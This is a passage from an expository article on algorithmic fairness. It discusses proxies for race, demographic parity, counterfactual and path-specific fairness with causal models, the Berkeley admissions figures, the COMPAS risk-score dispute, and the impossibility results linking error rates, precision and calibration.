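Postcode is the standard example of a proxy for race, because of housing segregation in the United States. Lenders' use of neighbourhoods to avoid Black borrowers is called redlining. Awkwardly for the predictive account, postcode doesn't qualify as a proxy, because it also carries information about wealth and income and so would help to predict repayment even among people of the same race. A defender could ask instead how much of postcode's predictive value comes through race, but would then have to say how much makes it a proxy. The causal account classes postcode as a proxy more directly, since past discrimination in housing helped to create the segregation.

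**A first name** reverses these results. The Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical bank whose records include several borrowers called Jamila, all of whom defaulted. If the name is predictive because it correlates with race, the predictive account classes it as a proxy, since a name doesn't itself affect anyone's finances. The name is harder to class as a proxy on the causal account, because parents choose names and a group may favour one for reasons unrelated to discrimination. The defaults might also be a coincidence, which would make using the name arbitrary. The Encyclopedia reports Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that this arbitrariness isn't a moral problem in itself, but becomes one if every lender relies on the same records, because people called Jamila then can't borrow anywhere.

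**Distance to a rival's store** was linked to the prices visitors saw on the website of Staples, an office-supplies retailer, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2012. The newspaper tested the site from more than 42,000 ZIP codes and found that people tended to see lower prices if there was an OfficeMax or Office Depot within 20 miles, according to TheBlaze's *Think You're Getting a Good Deal?* (2012). The site apparently guessed visitors' ZIP codes from their computers' network addresses, according to BGR's *Online Retailers Caught Using 'Discriminatory' Practices To Target Shopping Discounts*. Areas with the discounts had a higher average income, so poorer customers tended to pay more.

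The newspaper also tested whether prices correlated with race, local income and other factors. *Staples.com rips off poor people; let's take control of our online personas* (mathbabe, 2013) quotes the newspaper's report that distance to a rival's store had by far the strongest correlation and appeared to explain more than 90% of the pattern. The connection with income was loose. According to an account carried by MacSurfer, people in Manhattan and the much poorer Bronx regularly saw the higher prices, while those in Brooklyn and Queens almost always saw the discounts.

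On the predictive account, distance isn't a proxy here. It matters to Staples because a customer near a rival can easily shop there. If the rival closed its store, the price would presumably rise for the same residents, whose race and income would not have changed. The evidence about intent also suggests that distance isn't a proxy. The newspaper called the income pattern an apparent "unintended side effect", and Staples attributed its prices to costs such as rent and labour. On the causal account, the answer depends on why the rivals' stores were where they were. If chains avoided neighbourhoods that past discrimination had made poor, distance might count as a proxy for race, but the newspaper's figures don't show whether that happened.

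People may still find the prices unfair. The Encyclopedia connects this reaction with the idea behind disparate impact, the US legal term for a neutral-looking practice that burdens a protected group without adequate justification. Journalists also use the word "discrimination" when there is no intent to discriminate. ProPublica's *Breaking the Black Box* used the phrase "inadvertent discrimination" about The Princeton Review, a tutoring company that charged $6,600 to $8,400 for the same online course depending on the ZIP code.

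Intent is the least useful of the four accounts for learned programs, because often nobody chose the input for any purpose beyond accuracy. It also leaves open how to treat benign motives. A university might deliberately use postcodes to select by race, favouring certain areas to admit more students from a racial minority. Legal scholars disagree about whether that is permissible.

People often call an input a proxy to argue that it doesn't belong in T, the set of permitted inputs. If distance to a rival store is permitted, Staples came close to satisfying conditional demographic parity, since customers at the same distance mostly saw the same prices. Otherwise, the whole price gap between richer and poorer areas counts as a disparity.

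### Real differences and where they come from

The main objection to demographic parity is that it does not account for real differences between applicants. In the bank's earlier trial, 540 of 600 applicants in group A repaid, as did 260 of 400 in group B. A program that correctly predicted every outcome would approve exactly those people. Its approval rates would be 90% for group A and 65% for group B, which would violate demographic parity.

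To equalise the rates without changing the number of loans, the bank would have to approve 80% of each group. It would refuse 60 people in A who would have repaid and lend to 60 people in B who will default. If each repaid loan earns one unit and each default loses six, the bank's profit falls from 800 units to 380. If the bank could choose the common rate, it would earn more by approving 65% of each group, for a profit of 650 units. It would then turn away 150 reliable applicants in A, while group B would receive the same loans as without the requirement, so equal rates need not benefit the group with the lower rate.

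Demographic parity also does not control which members of a group get the loans. Kun adapts two examples from Dwork and colleagues to a bank that dislikes people with teal hair. The bank could lend to teal-haired applicants who are obviously bad risks, then cite their defaults as a reason to refuse other teal-haired applicants. Or it could refuse a highly creditworthy applicant with ordinary hair so it can point to her whenever a teal-haired applicant complains. The approval rates could be equal in both cases.

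Defenders of demographic parity reply that the differences may come from injustice. Sometimes the records reflect unjust decisions. If past loan officers rejected good applicants from group B, a program trained to imitate their decisions gains accuracy by repeating their prejudice. As Kun observes, enforcing parity must then reduce accuracy measured against those decisions, so the loss isn't evidence that the new decisions are worse. This is a good reason to distrust the records, but it supports equal approval rates only if accurate records would show about the same repayment rates for the groups.

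In other cases the records are accurate but reflect an unjust history. Black Americans have less wealth and lower incomes on average than white Americans, so a bank that never asks about race may still lend to them less often. Hellman argues that if past discrimination caused the difference, a bank that acts on it may compound the original wrong, and therefore has a moral reason not to do so. Benjamin Eidelson, another legal scholar whose work the Encyclopedia discusses, argues instead from consequences. He holds that inequality along racial lines does harm, and that decisions that perpetuate it add to that harm.

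Both arguments give a bank a reason to narrow the gap, but neither requires exactly equal rates. Hellman accepts that other considerations can outweigh the reason not to compound an injustice. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested a different way to act on that reason, which is to predict repayment as accurately as possible and then openly subsidise the loans that society wants to encourage. The public would see the cost of the subsidy and share it, provided that it agreed to pay. Under demographic parity, the burden falls on the bank and on the reliable applicants in group A whom it turns away.

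## Causal definitions of dependence

Suppose a woman says a university rejected her because of her sex, and she had applied to a department that rejects most applicants. The department might still have rejected her if her form had listed a different sex, so the decision could satisfy noninterference. But her sex may have influenced which department she applied to, for instance because her school steered girls away from mathematics. Comparing admission rates can show that the university admits women less often, but not why. To judge her complaint, we need to know how sex affects the other inputs as well as how it affects the decision.

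### A small causal model

A causal model is a set of equations, each of which states how one fact about a person results from others. Teuber and Beckert give an invented example about car insurance, adapted from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*:

engine power = 3 × sex + 8 × aggressiveness

accident risk = 20 × aggressiveness

Let sex be 0 for women and 1 for men, and let aggressiveness run from 0 to 1. In this model, men buy more powerful cars than women, and aggressive drivers more powerful cars than calm ones, but only aggressiveness causes accidents. The insurer knows each driver's sex and engine power but can't observe aggressiveness. It wants to charge more to drivers whose accident risk is above 12, meaning those with aggressiveness above 0.6.

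The model includes no causes of sex or aggressiveness, so they are background factors, which we write as B. Researchers usually draw such a model as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and don't allow a chain of arrows to lead back to its starting point.

The equations work in one direction only. If a law required every car to have an engine power of 2, we would replace the first equation with "engine power = 2" and leave the second unchanged. Accident risk would stay the same, although someone who knew only that powerful cars have more accidents might expect it to fall.

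### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues define a decision rule as counterfactually fair if each person would have received the same decision had their protected attribute been different, along with everything that this difference would have changed.

1. Infer his background factors. His aggressiveness must be (6.2 − 3)/8 = 0.4.
2. Set his sex to 0 and leave his aggressiveness at 0.4.
3. Recompute everything that depends on sex. His engine power becomes 8 × 0.4 = 3.2.
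4. Compare the decisions for the actual man and the hypothetical woman.

Teuber and Beckert fitted two programs for the insurer. One uses only engine power and raises the premium if it is at least about 5.6. This program charges the man more but would not have done so if he had been a woman, so it is not counterfactually fair. The other program also uses the driver's sex. In effect, it subtracts about 3 from the engine power of men's cars and raises the premium if the result is at least about 4.5. The result is about 3.2 for both the man and his female counterpart, so neither pays more.

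The program that reads sex is therefore counterfactually fair, and the program that ignores it is not. Under noninterference, the verdicts are reversed. If we change only the sex on the man's form and leave his engine power at 6.2, the program that reads sex raises the premium, because a woman with such a powerful car would have to be an aggressive driver. However, Kusner and colleagues show that if sex also affected the outcome directly, a program fitted to predict the outcome from sex and engine power would not be counterfactually fair.

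Often the other inputs don't reveal the background factors exactly, so the definition uses probabilities:

Pr(D(g₁) = d | G = g₁, U = u) = Pr(D(g₂) = d | G = g₁, U = u)

for every decision d and all g₁, g₂ and u. Here D(g) is the decision the person would receive if their group were g and everything that depends on group had changed accordingly. Both sides are conditional on the actual group, g₁, because it is part of the evidence about the person's background factors. The requirement applies to people with each combination of inputs separately. A rule that merely made group irrelevant on average could harm half the population and favour the other half.

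Kusner and colleagues tried the definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They believed that race and sex affected all of these, so they couldn't use the scores directly. One of their methods predicts each score from race and sex, then uses only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The average size of the error in predicting first-year grades (the root-mean-square error) was 0.918 with this method, compared with 0.873 for a method that used race, sex and the scores, and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex.

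The loss of accuracy is small, but the method assumes that race and sex raise or lower everyone's scores by fixed amounts. It also removes every average difference between the groups, whatever its cause. When the background factors can be calculated exactly and are independent of group, as in this method, predictions based on them also satisfy demographic parity, so the objection that equal rates ignore real differences applies here too. Kusner and colleagues answer it by asking what caused the differences. Suppose a prejudiced employer refuses to hire a qualified man because of his race, and he then defaults on a loan because he has no income. A program that predicted every default correctly would refuse him the loan. It would not be counterfactually fair, because he would have repaid the loan had his race been different.

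### Joining the causal model to the program

A causal model is a program that takes background factors as input and computes a person's group and other inputs to the decision rule. Teuber and Beckert connect this program to the decision rule P. The joined program takes a group g and background factors b, uses the causal model to compute the other inputs u, and returns P(g, u). They prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, the original rule is counterfactually fair exactly when the joined program satisfies noninterference with respect to G.

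The two conditions coincide because P is deterministic. Someone's actual group and other inputs determine the actual decision, so the decision in the hypothetical case must match it with certainty, whichever background factors the person has. The decision therefore can't change when G changes and B stays the same, which is noninterference for the joined program. So an auditor can use the tools from computer security and add the causal model as a few more lines of code.

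The fairness spread of the joined insurance program is 0.36 if the insurer looks only at engine power, so 36% of drivers would have received the opposite decision if their sex had been different. The spread is 0 if the insurer also considers sex.

Adding a causal model can also reverse a comparison between programs. When age and credit score were independent, the score-only loan program had a spread of 0, and the mixed program, which set a higher cut-off for older applicants, had a spread of 0.2. Teuber and Beckert then suppose that the score is income plus a rank for the applicant's postcode, and that older applicants tend to live in higher-ranked areas. The score-only program now has a spread of 0.27 and the mixed program has a spread of 0.23, because the higher cut-off partly offsets the advantage older applicants get from their postcodes.

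### Two routes at Berkeley

In 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate programs at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, according to *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, a set of course notes based on a statistics textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves. The textbook breaks down the figures for six majors.

| Major | Men admitted (of applicants) | Women admitted (of applicants) |
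|---|---|---|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
| B | 63% of 560 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |

These figures give admission rates of about 45% for men and 30% for women for the six majors combined. Yet women had the higher rate in four of the six. About half of the men applied to A or B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, which uses the same textbook, calculates that if men and women had applied to the six majors in the same proportions, the overall rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women.

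Sex could affect admission directly, if an admissions committee treats an applicant differently because of her sex, or indirectly, if her sex affects which major she chooses and the major affects her chance of admission. Overall admission rates combine both effects, while the rates within each major are evidence about the direct effect alone.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, describe two ways to define the direct effect. One is to imagine requiring everyone to apply to the same major and then changing only the sex reported on the forms, which gives a separate answer for each major. The other is to let applicants choose their majors as they actually did and again change only the reported sex. This gives one answer for the applicants as they were.

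Nobody ran either experiment at Berkeley. The table can substitute for them only if the men and women who applied to a given major were otherwise alike. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, draws a fuller diagram of the case that includes career objectives and unrecorded aptitude. If the women who applied to major A were unusually able, for example, their 82% admission rate could conceal discrimination against them.

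### Permitted and forbidden routes

Basic counterfactual fairness forbids both routes. The hypothetical man in our opening case might have applied to another department and got in, so the university would fail the test even if its committees ignored sex. Kusner and colleagues therefore also define a path-dependent version, in which someone sorts the routes into permitted and forbidden ones. We then change the person's group as before, but keep the inputs on permitted routes at their actual values and recompute only the rest. If choice of department is permitted, the test compares a woman with a man who applied to the same department.

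Kilbertus and colleagues independently proposed causal criteria in the same year, and Kusner and colleagues credit them with discussing path-specific variants. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025), state-of-the-art criteria count only certain causal paths as discriminatory. The paper cites Plečko and Bareinboim's 2024 work among the causal approaches to fairness.

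The admissions records do not determine which causal routes are acceptable. Kusner and colleagues consider the indirect route at Berkeley acceptable if the choice of major was under the applicants' control. Someone who thinks that schools discouraged girls from entering some fields could accept the same figures and causal diagram but reject that route. Another person might accept that women chose freely but object that the university provided too few places in the fields they preferred.

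Whether a route is labelled as permitted can decide which of two programs counts as fairer. Teuber and Beckert recalculated the spread of their loan programs with postcode as a permitted route, reasoning that a lender may need to know the value of a house that secures a loan.

| Route from age through postcode | Spread of score-only program | Spread of mixed program |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 0.27 | 0.23 |
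| Permitted | 0 | 0.19 |

The programs, the applicants and the causal model are the same in both rows.

### Different models that fit the same data

The arrows and equations are also open to dispute, and data can settle only part of the dispute. In Teuber and Beckert's loan model, postcode ranks run from −3 to 3 for younger applicants and from −1 to 5 for older ones, with every rank equally likely. The model draws each applicant's ranks for the two age groups separately, so a younger applicant who lives in one of the worst areas might live in one of the best if she were older.

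Suppose instead that every applicant would live in an area ranked exactly two points higher if they were older. This model predicts the same distribution of ages, incomes and postcodes as the original, so no quantity of loan records could distinguish the two. Even randomly assigning ages, if that were possible, would give the same results under both. But under the new model the mixed program is counterfactually fair, with a spread of 0, because its cut-off is two points higher for older applicants, which cancels their two-point advantage. Under the original model its spread is 0.23, which means that nearly a quarter of applicants would have received a different decision.

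Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even experimental data, and they recommend treating whatever can't be tested as provisional conjecture. The most cautious approach is to base decisions only on inputs that the protected attribute doesn't affect. This requires knowing which facts come before which, but not the equations. Few such inputs exist when the attribute is race or sex. Another approach is to list several plausible models and require a rule to be approximately fair under all of them. This protects people only if one of the listed models is close to the truth. Path-specific methods have the same difficulty because they assume that the causal diagram is known, as the blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) notes.

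### Whether anyone can change sex and hold the rest fixed

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that any causal model with an arrow from sex to choice of major misdescribes what sex is, an objection that better data would not resolve.

1. In a causal model, each arrow stands for a separate mechanism, which someone could in principle alter without altering the others. This assumption is called modularity.
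2. A model with an arrow from sex to choice of major therefore treats sex as something that would keep its meaning and its other effects whatever men and women chose to study.
3. But social patterns, such as more men than women studying mathematics, are part of what being a man or a woman consists in.
4. Anyone who changed those patterns would therefore change what sex is, and not merely one of its effects.
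5. So nobody can change sex and hold the rest fixed, or separate a direct effect of sex from its indirect effects.

Most of the dispute concerns the claim about social patterns. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish what causes a thing from what makes it the thing it is. August is by definition part of summer in the northern hemisphere, so its being August doesn't cause it to be summer there. Similarly, belief in the resurrection is part of what Catholicism is, rather than an effect of being Catholic. They think mathematics is related to being male in the same way, and call it "a male-y thing".

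Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend the claim by comparing sex with attached earlobes. If an admissions officer rejected people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them, the decision would be irrational and perhaps cruel. But it would not be the kind of discrimination that worries us in the case of sex, because attached earlobes make no difference to how people live. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be a more serious wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that sex is a category worth protecting because of the "indirect effects" in the diagrams, so a model that separates sex from these effects leaves out the reason for concern.

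Their objection is consistent with individual exceptions to the pattern. A woman can major in mathematics, just as a Catholic can stay away from Mass. This suggests a partial defence of counterfactual fairness, which imagines a change in one applicant and leaves the rest of society as it is. The objection is stronger against questions about what would happen if men and women applied to mathematics in equal numbers, since sex might mean something different in such a society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would not accept the defence, because they take causal diagrams to be claims about how sex works in general, and individual cases to be only evidence for those claims.

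Kohler-Hausmann had already made a similar argument about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. Her objection goes beyond the fact that experimenters can't change someone's race. Kusner and colleagues take the opposite view, treating "changing race" as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if no one could make them all together.

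### Changing the signal instead

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that many tests of discrimination don't require anyone to change race. In a well-known experiment, researchers sent employers résumés with names that readers associate with Black or white applicants. They changed a signal of race in the way it would have differed had the applicant's race been different. A name works as a signal only if employers associate it with a race. The researchers left out Maurice and Jerome, for example, because survey respondents did not identify them as African American names, although birth records showed that they were disproportionately so.

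Weinberger adapts Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. If people also stepped aside for an ordinary person given a cape and stick, we would learn that they treat Royals differently, though the test would not explain why Royals have their status. Weinberger concludes that such tests can detect discrimination even if the category is socially constructed.

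The reply works best for the direct route. Changing the sex on application forms would reveal whether Berkeley's committees treated men and women differently, but not why women applied to the majors they did. Weinberger limits the argument to cases where a person or institution detects someone's race, and sets aside practices such as redlining that rely on proxies. Counterfactual fairness requires us to recompute the applicant's education, income and address as well as change their race or sex.

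Mossé and colleagues doubt that the reply meets the objection even for the direct route. If every socially meaningful fact about a person is merely a signal of race, then race itself consists only of appearance and ancestry, the view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. Mossé and colleagues instead describe the person at two levels. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object because it is crimson, and also because it is red. Nobody can change the object from red to blue without changing its shade, but this is no reason to deny that redness causes the pecking. In the same way, race can summarise many facts, including name, ancestry and education, and cause a decision through them. Modularity then has to hold only within each level.

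For the summary to work well, different ways of changing race should have about the same effect. Mossé and colleagues admit that they may not. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé might affect an employer differently from replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. Researchers also have to decide which facts to change together. In one of Mossé and colleagues' examples, a male and a female actor attend job interviews in identical makeup and skirts. The test holds everything but gender fixed, yet an employer who rejects only the man may be reacting to the way he violates norms about how men dress. Whether those norms are part of gender, and so should vary with it, is partly a moral question. In their later paper, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can test for discrimination, provided that they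 state and defend theories of what race is and what fair treatment requires.

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects an assumption both sides share, that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. Suppose a prosecutor reads the file of a Black man arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. We can compare how the prosecutor treats him with how the prosecutor would have treated a white man arrested in Brownsville, or one arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side. Leavitt argues that both comparisons define causal effects. Membership of a racial category depends on actual or presumed descent, so it can stay fixed while the neighbourhood varies, even if neighbourhood is part of what the category means socially.

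The choice of comparison can change the result of a study. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning that tested whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. The voters showed no detectable preference when the candidates' other traits had the same distribution whatever their ethnicity, but they preferred the Hispanic candidates when those traits varied with ethnicity as they do in society.

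## Criteria based on errors and risk scores, and why they conflict

Applying a causal definition requires a model of how race or sex affects the rest of a person's life. Other criteria require only three facts about each person: their group, what the program predicted, and what happened afterwards. In 2016, two of these criteria led to opposite conclusions about whether COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was fair.

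### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) turns the answers to a questionnaire into a risk score from 1 to 10. The questions cover prior arrests, crime among friends and family, work, housing, drug use and personality, but not race. Northpointe, which made the program, labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the news report that started the dispute, such scores inform decisions about who goes free at every stage of the criminal justice system.

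The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a medium or high score as "higher risk". A false positive here is someone COMPAS labelled higher risk who did not reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
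|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk by COMPAS. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to have been labeled low risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

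Northpointe answered that a higher-risk label meant about the same thing for both groups, since 63% of Black defendants with that label and 59% of white defendants with it reoffended. Flores and colleagues added that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

Some critics thought that a medium score shouldn't count as higher risk. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rates were 16% and 5%, a wider gap in relative terms. A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a more serious problem. The data mistakenly included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this changes the precision but hardly affects the error rates, because each error rate is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

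### Equal errors and equal meaning

ProPublica's complaint was that COMPAS violated equalized odds, which requires the false positive and false negative rates to be the same in each group:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for y = 0 and y = 1.

Here D is the label and Y is whether the person reoffends. Setting y = 0 compares false positive rates. Setting y = 1 compares the shares of reoffenders whom the program identified, and therefore also compares false negative rates.

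Northpointe appealed to predictive parity, under which people given the same prediction have the outcome equally often in each group:

Pr(Y = 1 | D = d, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | D = d, G = B) for d = 0 and d = 1.

COMPAS comes within four percentage points of equal reoffending rates for the higher-risk label. The gap is slightly larger for the low-risk label, where 35% of the Black defendants who received it reoffended, compared with 29% of the white defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) requires equality only for the higher-risk label.

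Calibration extends predictive parity to scores:

Pr(Y = 1 | score = s, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | score = s, G = B) for every s.

If the scores are probabilities, a stricter version also requires both sides to equal s, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 reoffend, whatever their group. Calibrated scores can still violate predictive parity once someone applies a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, and everyone above it scores 0.9 in group A but 0.6 in group B. If the scores are calibrated, 90% of the people labelled higher risk reoffend in group A and 60% in group B.

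Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity are the three independence conditions that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish.

| Criterion | What must be independent |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | D of G |
| Equalized odds | D of G, given Y |
| Predictive parity | Y of G, given D |

Swapping D and Y in the definition of equalized odds gives predictive parity. Equalized odds matters to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being labelled higher risk anyway, while predictive parity matters to a judge who sees the label and wants to know the chance that the defendant will reoffend.

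### Why they conflict

Chouldechova derived an equation that connects the error rates with precision. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of the pN people who will reoffend, the program correctly labels a share of 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. If FPR is the false positive rate, then

true positives = pN × (1 − FNR)

false positives = (1 − p)N × FPR.

If PPV ("positive predictive value") is the precision, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting this equal to the ratio of the two expressions above and solving for FPR gives

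FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that precision is 0.6, the false negative rate is 0.4, and the base rates are 50% and 30%. The factors that depend on precision and the false negative rate multiply to 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 for both groups. The factor that depends on the base rate is 1 for the first group and 3/7 for the second, so the false positive rates are 40% and 17.1%. With 1,000 people in each group, the counts are as follows.

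| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, higher risk | 300 | 180 |
| Reoffend, low risk | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend, higher risk | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend, low risk | 300 | 580 |

In both groups, three out of five people labeled higher-risk will reoffend. But among people who will not reoffend, 200 of 500 in the first group get the label, compared with 120 of 700 in the second.

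The low-risk label still means different things in the two groups, because 40% of the people who have it reoffend in the first and 17.1% in the second. Suppose we correct this too, so that in both groups 60% of people labelled higher risk and 20% of people labelled low risk reoffend. To match the base rates, the program must label 750 people higher risk in the first group and 250 in the second. The false positive rates become 60% and 14%, and the false negative rates 10% and 50%. The group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives, which is the pattern ProPublica found.

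In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had a false positive rate of 32% and a false negative rate of 37% in both groups, as it did overall, its precision would have been 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants. Removing the disparity in error rates that ProPublica complained about would therefore have created a disparity in precision, the kind Northpointe said COMPAS avoided. A judge would then have had reason to give a high-risk label more weight for a Black defendant than for a white one.

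If judges act on the labels, unequal error rates lead to unequal penalties. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which people labelled higher risk receive a longer penalty. Among people who will not reoffend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label added ten months, Black defendants who will not reoffend would serve 2.1 months more on average than white defendants who will not reoffend.

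Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated in the strict sense within each group, the average score of people who have the outcome is the same in each group, and so is the average score of people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the program predicts perfectly.

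The reason is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let a be the average score of people who don't have the outcome and b the average score of people who do. Then

p = p × b + (1 − p) × a,

which rearranges to p(1 − b) = (1 − p)a. If a and b are the same for two groups with different base rates, this can hold for both only if a = 0 and b = 1. Everyone who has the outcome then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

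When base rates are equal, a program can satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, though that score can't tell people apart. Equal base rates make the conditions compatible but don't guarantee that a given program meets them. The theorem also has an approximate version, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that none of this depends on who or what produces the scores, so it also applies to a judge's own estimates of risk.

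The conflict arises in lending too, even if a bank knows everyone's exact chance of repayment and applies one cut-off to all. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Procaccia and de Raaij, 2026) gives an example in which repayment chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100% in one group and from 50% to 100% in another. If the bank lends at 75% or above, it refuses 56% of the people who would have repaid in the first group and 42% in the second.

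### Partial satisfaction

The theorems concern exact equality, or something close to it. Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, instead ask which combinations of violations are possible. One of their measures is mutual information, written I, which is zero when two quantities are independent and grows as one reveals more about the other. Their proof contains an equation that links all three independence criteria:

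I(G; Y | D) = I(G; D | Y) + I(G; Y) − I(G; D).

The left-hand side is the violation of predictive parity. The terms on the right are the violation of equalized odds, the strength of the connection between group and outcome, and the violation of demographic parity. If base rates differ, the middle term is positive, so a program can satisfy predictive parity only if it violates demographic parity by at least that amount.

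Benger and Ligett prove that, when the inputs already contain everything that group membership could reveal about the outcome, the best available combinations of equalized odds and predictive parity lie on a convex curve. Allowing a larger violation of equalized odds never increases the smallest possible violation of predictive parity. Because the curve is convex, a program that gives up a little predictive parity may come much closer to equalized odds, so a designer doesn't have to abandon either criterion.

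Predictive parity may be impossible if the inputs omit certain information. Suppose that 90% of group A and 65% of group B repay their loans, and that a bank knows only each applicant's favourite colour, which is unrelated to group or repayment. Whichever colours the bank approves, 90% of its borrowers from A and 65% of its borrowers from B will repay. More generally, Benger and Ligett show that no program can achieve predictive parity if its inputs reveal less about a person's group than the outcome does. Unawareness can therefore prevent a program from meeting the criterion that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS.

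The two criteria can also be compatible in less trivial cases when there are more than two possible outcomes. In Benger and Ligett's example, which we can think of as three tests, members of one group pass each test with probability 1/2 and members of the other with probability 1/4. The outcome is the exact pattern of passes and failures, and the program reports only the number of passes. Equalized odds holds because the pattern determines the number. Predictive parity holds because patterns with the same number of passes are equally likely within each group. Both hold even though the groups have different base rates and the number of passes doesn't always determine the pattern.

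Another approach is to weaken one of the criteria. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a condition called Spanning, which follows from calibration but is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

### Coins and rooms

If the criteria conflict, perhaps fairness doesn't require all of them. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that fairness requires at most calibration.

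1. Everyone receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B.
2. A program predicts how each person's coin will land. It uses the chance on the label as the score, and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.
3. This program is perfectly fair to everyone with respect to their room. It ignores rooms, it uses the one relevant fact, and that fact has nothing to do with the room. No other program could be expected to predict as well.
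4. The program can nevertheless violate equalized odds, predictive parity for yes-or-no predictions, demographic parity and several other statistical criteria, all at once and with equal base rates.
5. If a perfectly fair program can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
6. So fairness requires none of the statistical criteria considered, except perhaps calibration, which this program always satisfies.

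An example with 20 people in each room supports the fourth step. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
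| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The program makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50 and so harder to predict. It would have treated anyone in room B the same way if they had been in room A.

One objection is that nobody is treated unfairly if nothing depends on the predictions. Hedden replies that we could attach prizes to them, and the program would still not treat anyone differently because of their room. Hedden also accepts the objection that race, unlike a room, is a basis of historical oppression and influences the features that programs use. But one case in which a fair program violates a criterion, however artificial, is enough for the argument. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply by Viganò,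 Hertweck and colleagues, who hold that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. If so, a criterion could be unnecessary for coins and still necessary for defendants. The coin example refutes the claim that every fair predictor must have equal error rates, but it can't rule out a requirement limited to groups that have suffered injustice.

On Hedden's view, the rejected criteria can still be evidence of unfairness. For example, unequal error rates might indicate that a program uses a proxy. A fair prediction can also lead to an unfair decision, and the remedy then may be to change how courts use the score.

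### What a score means for one person

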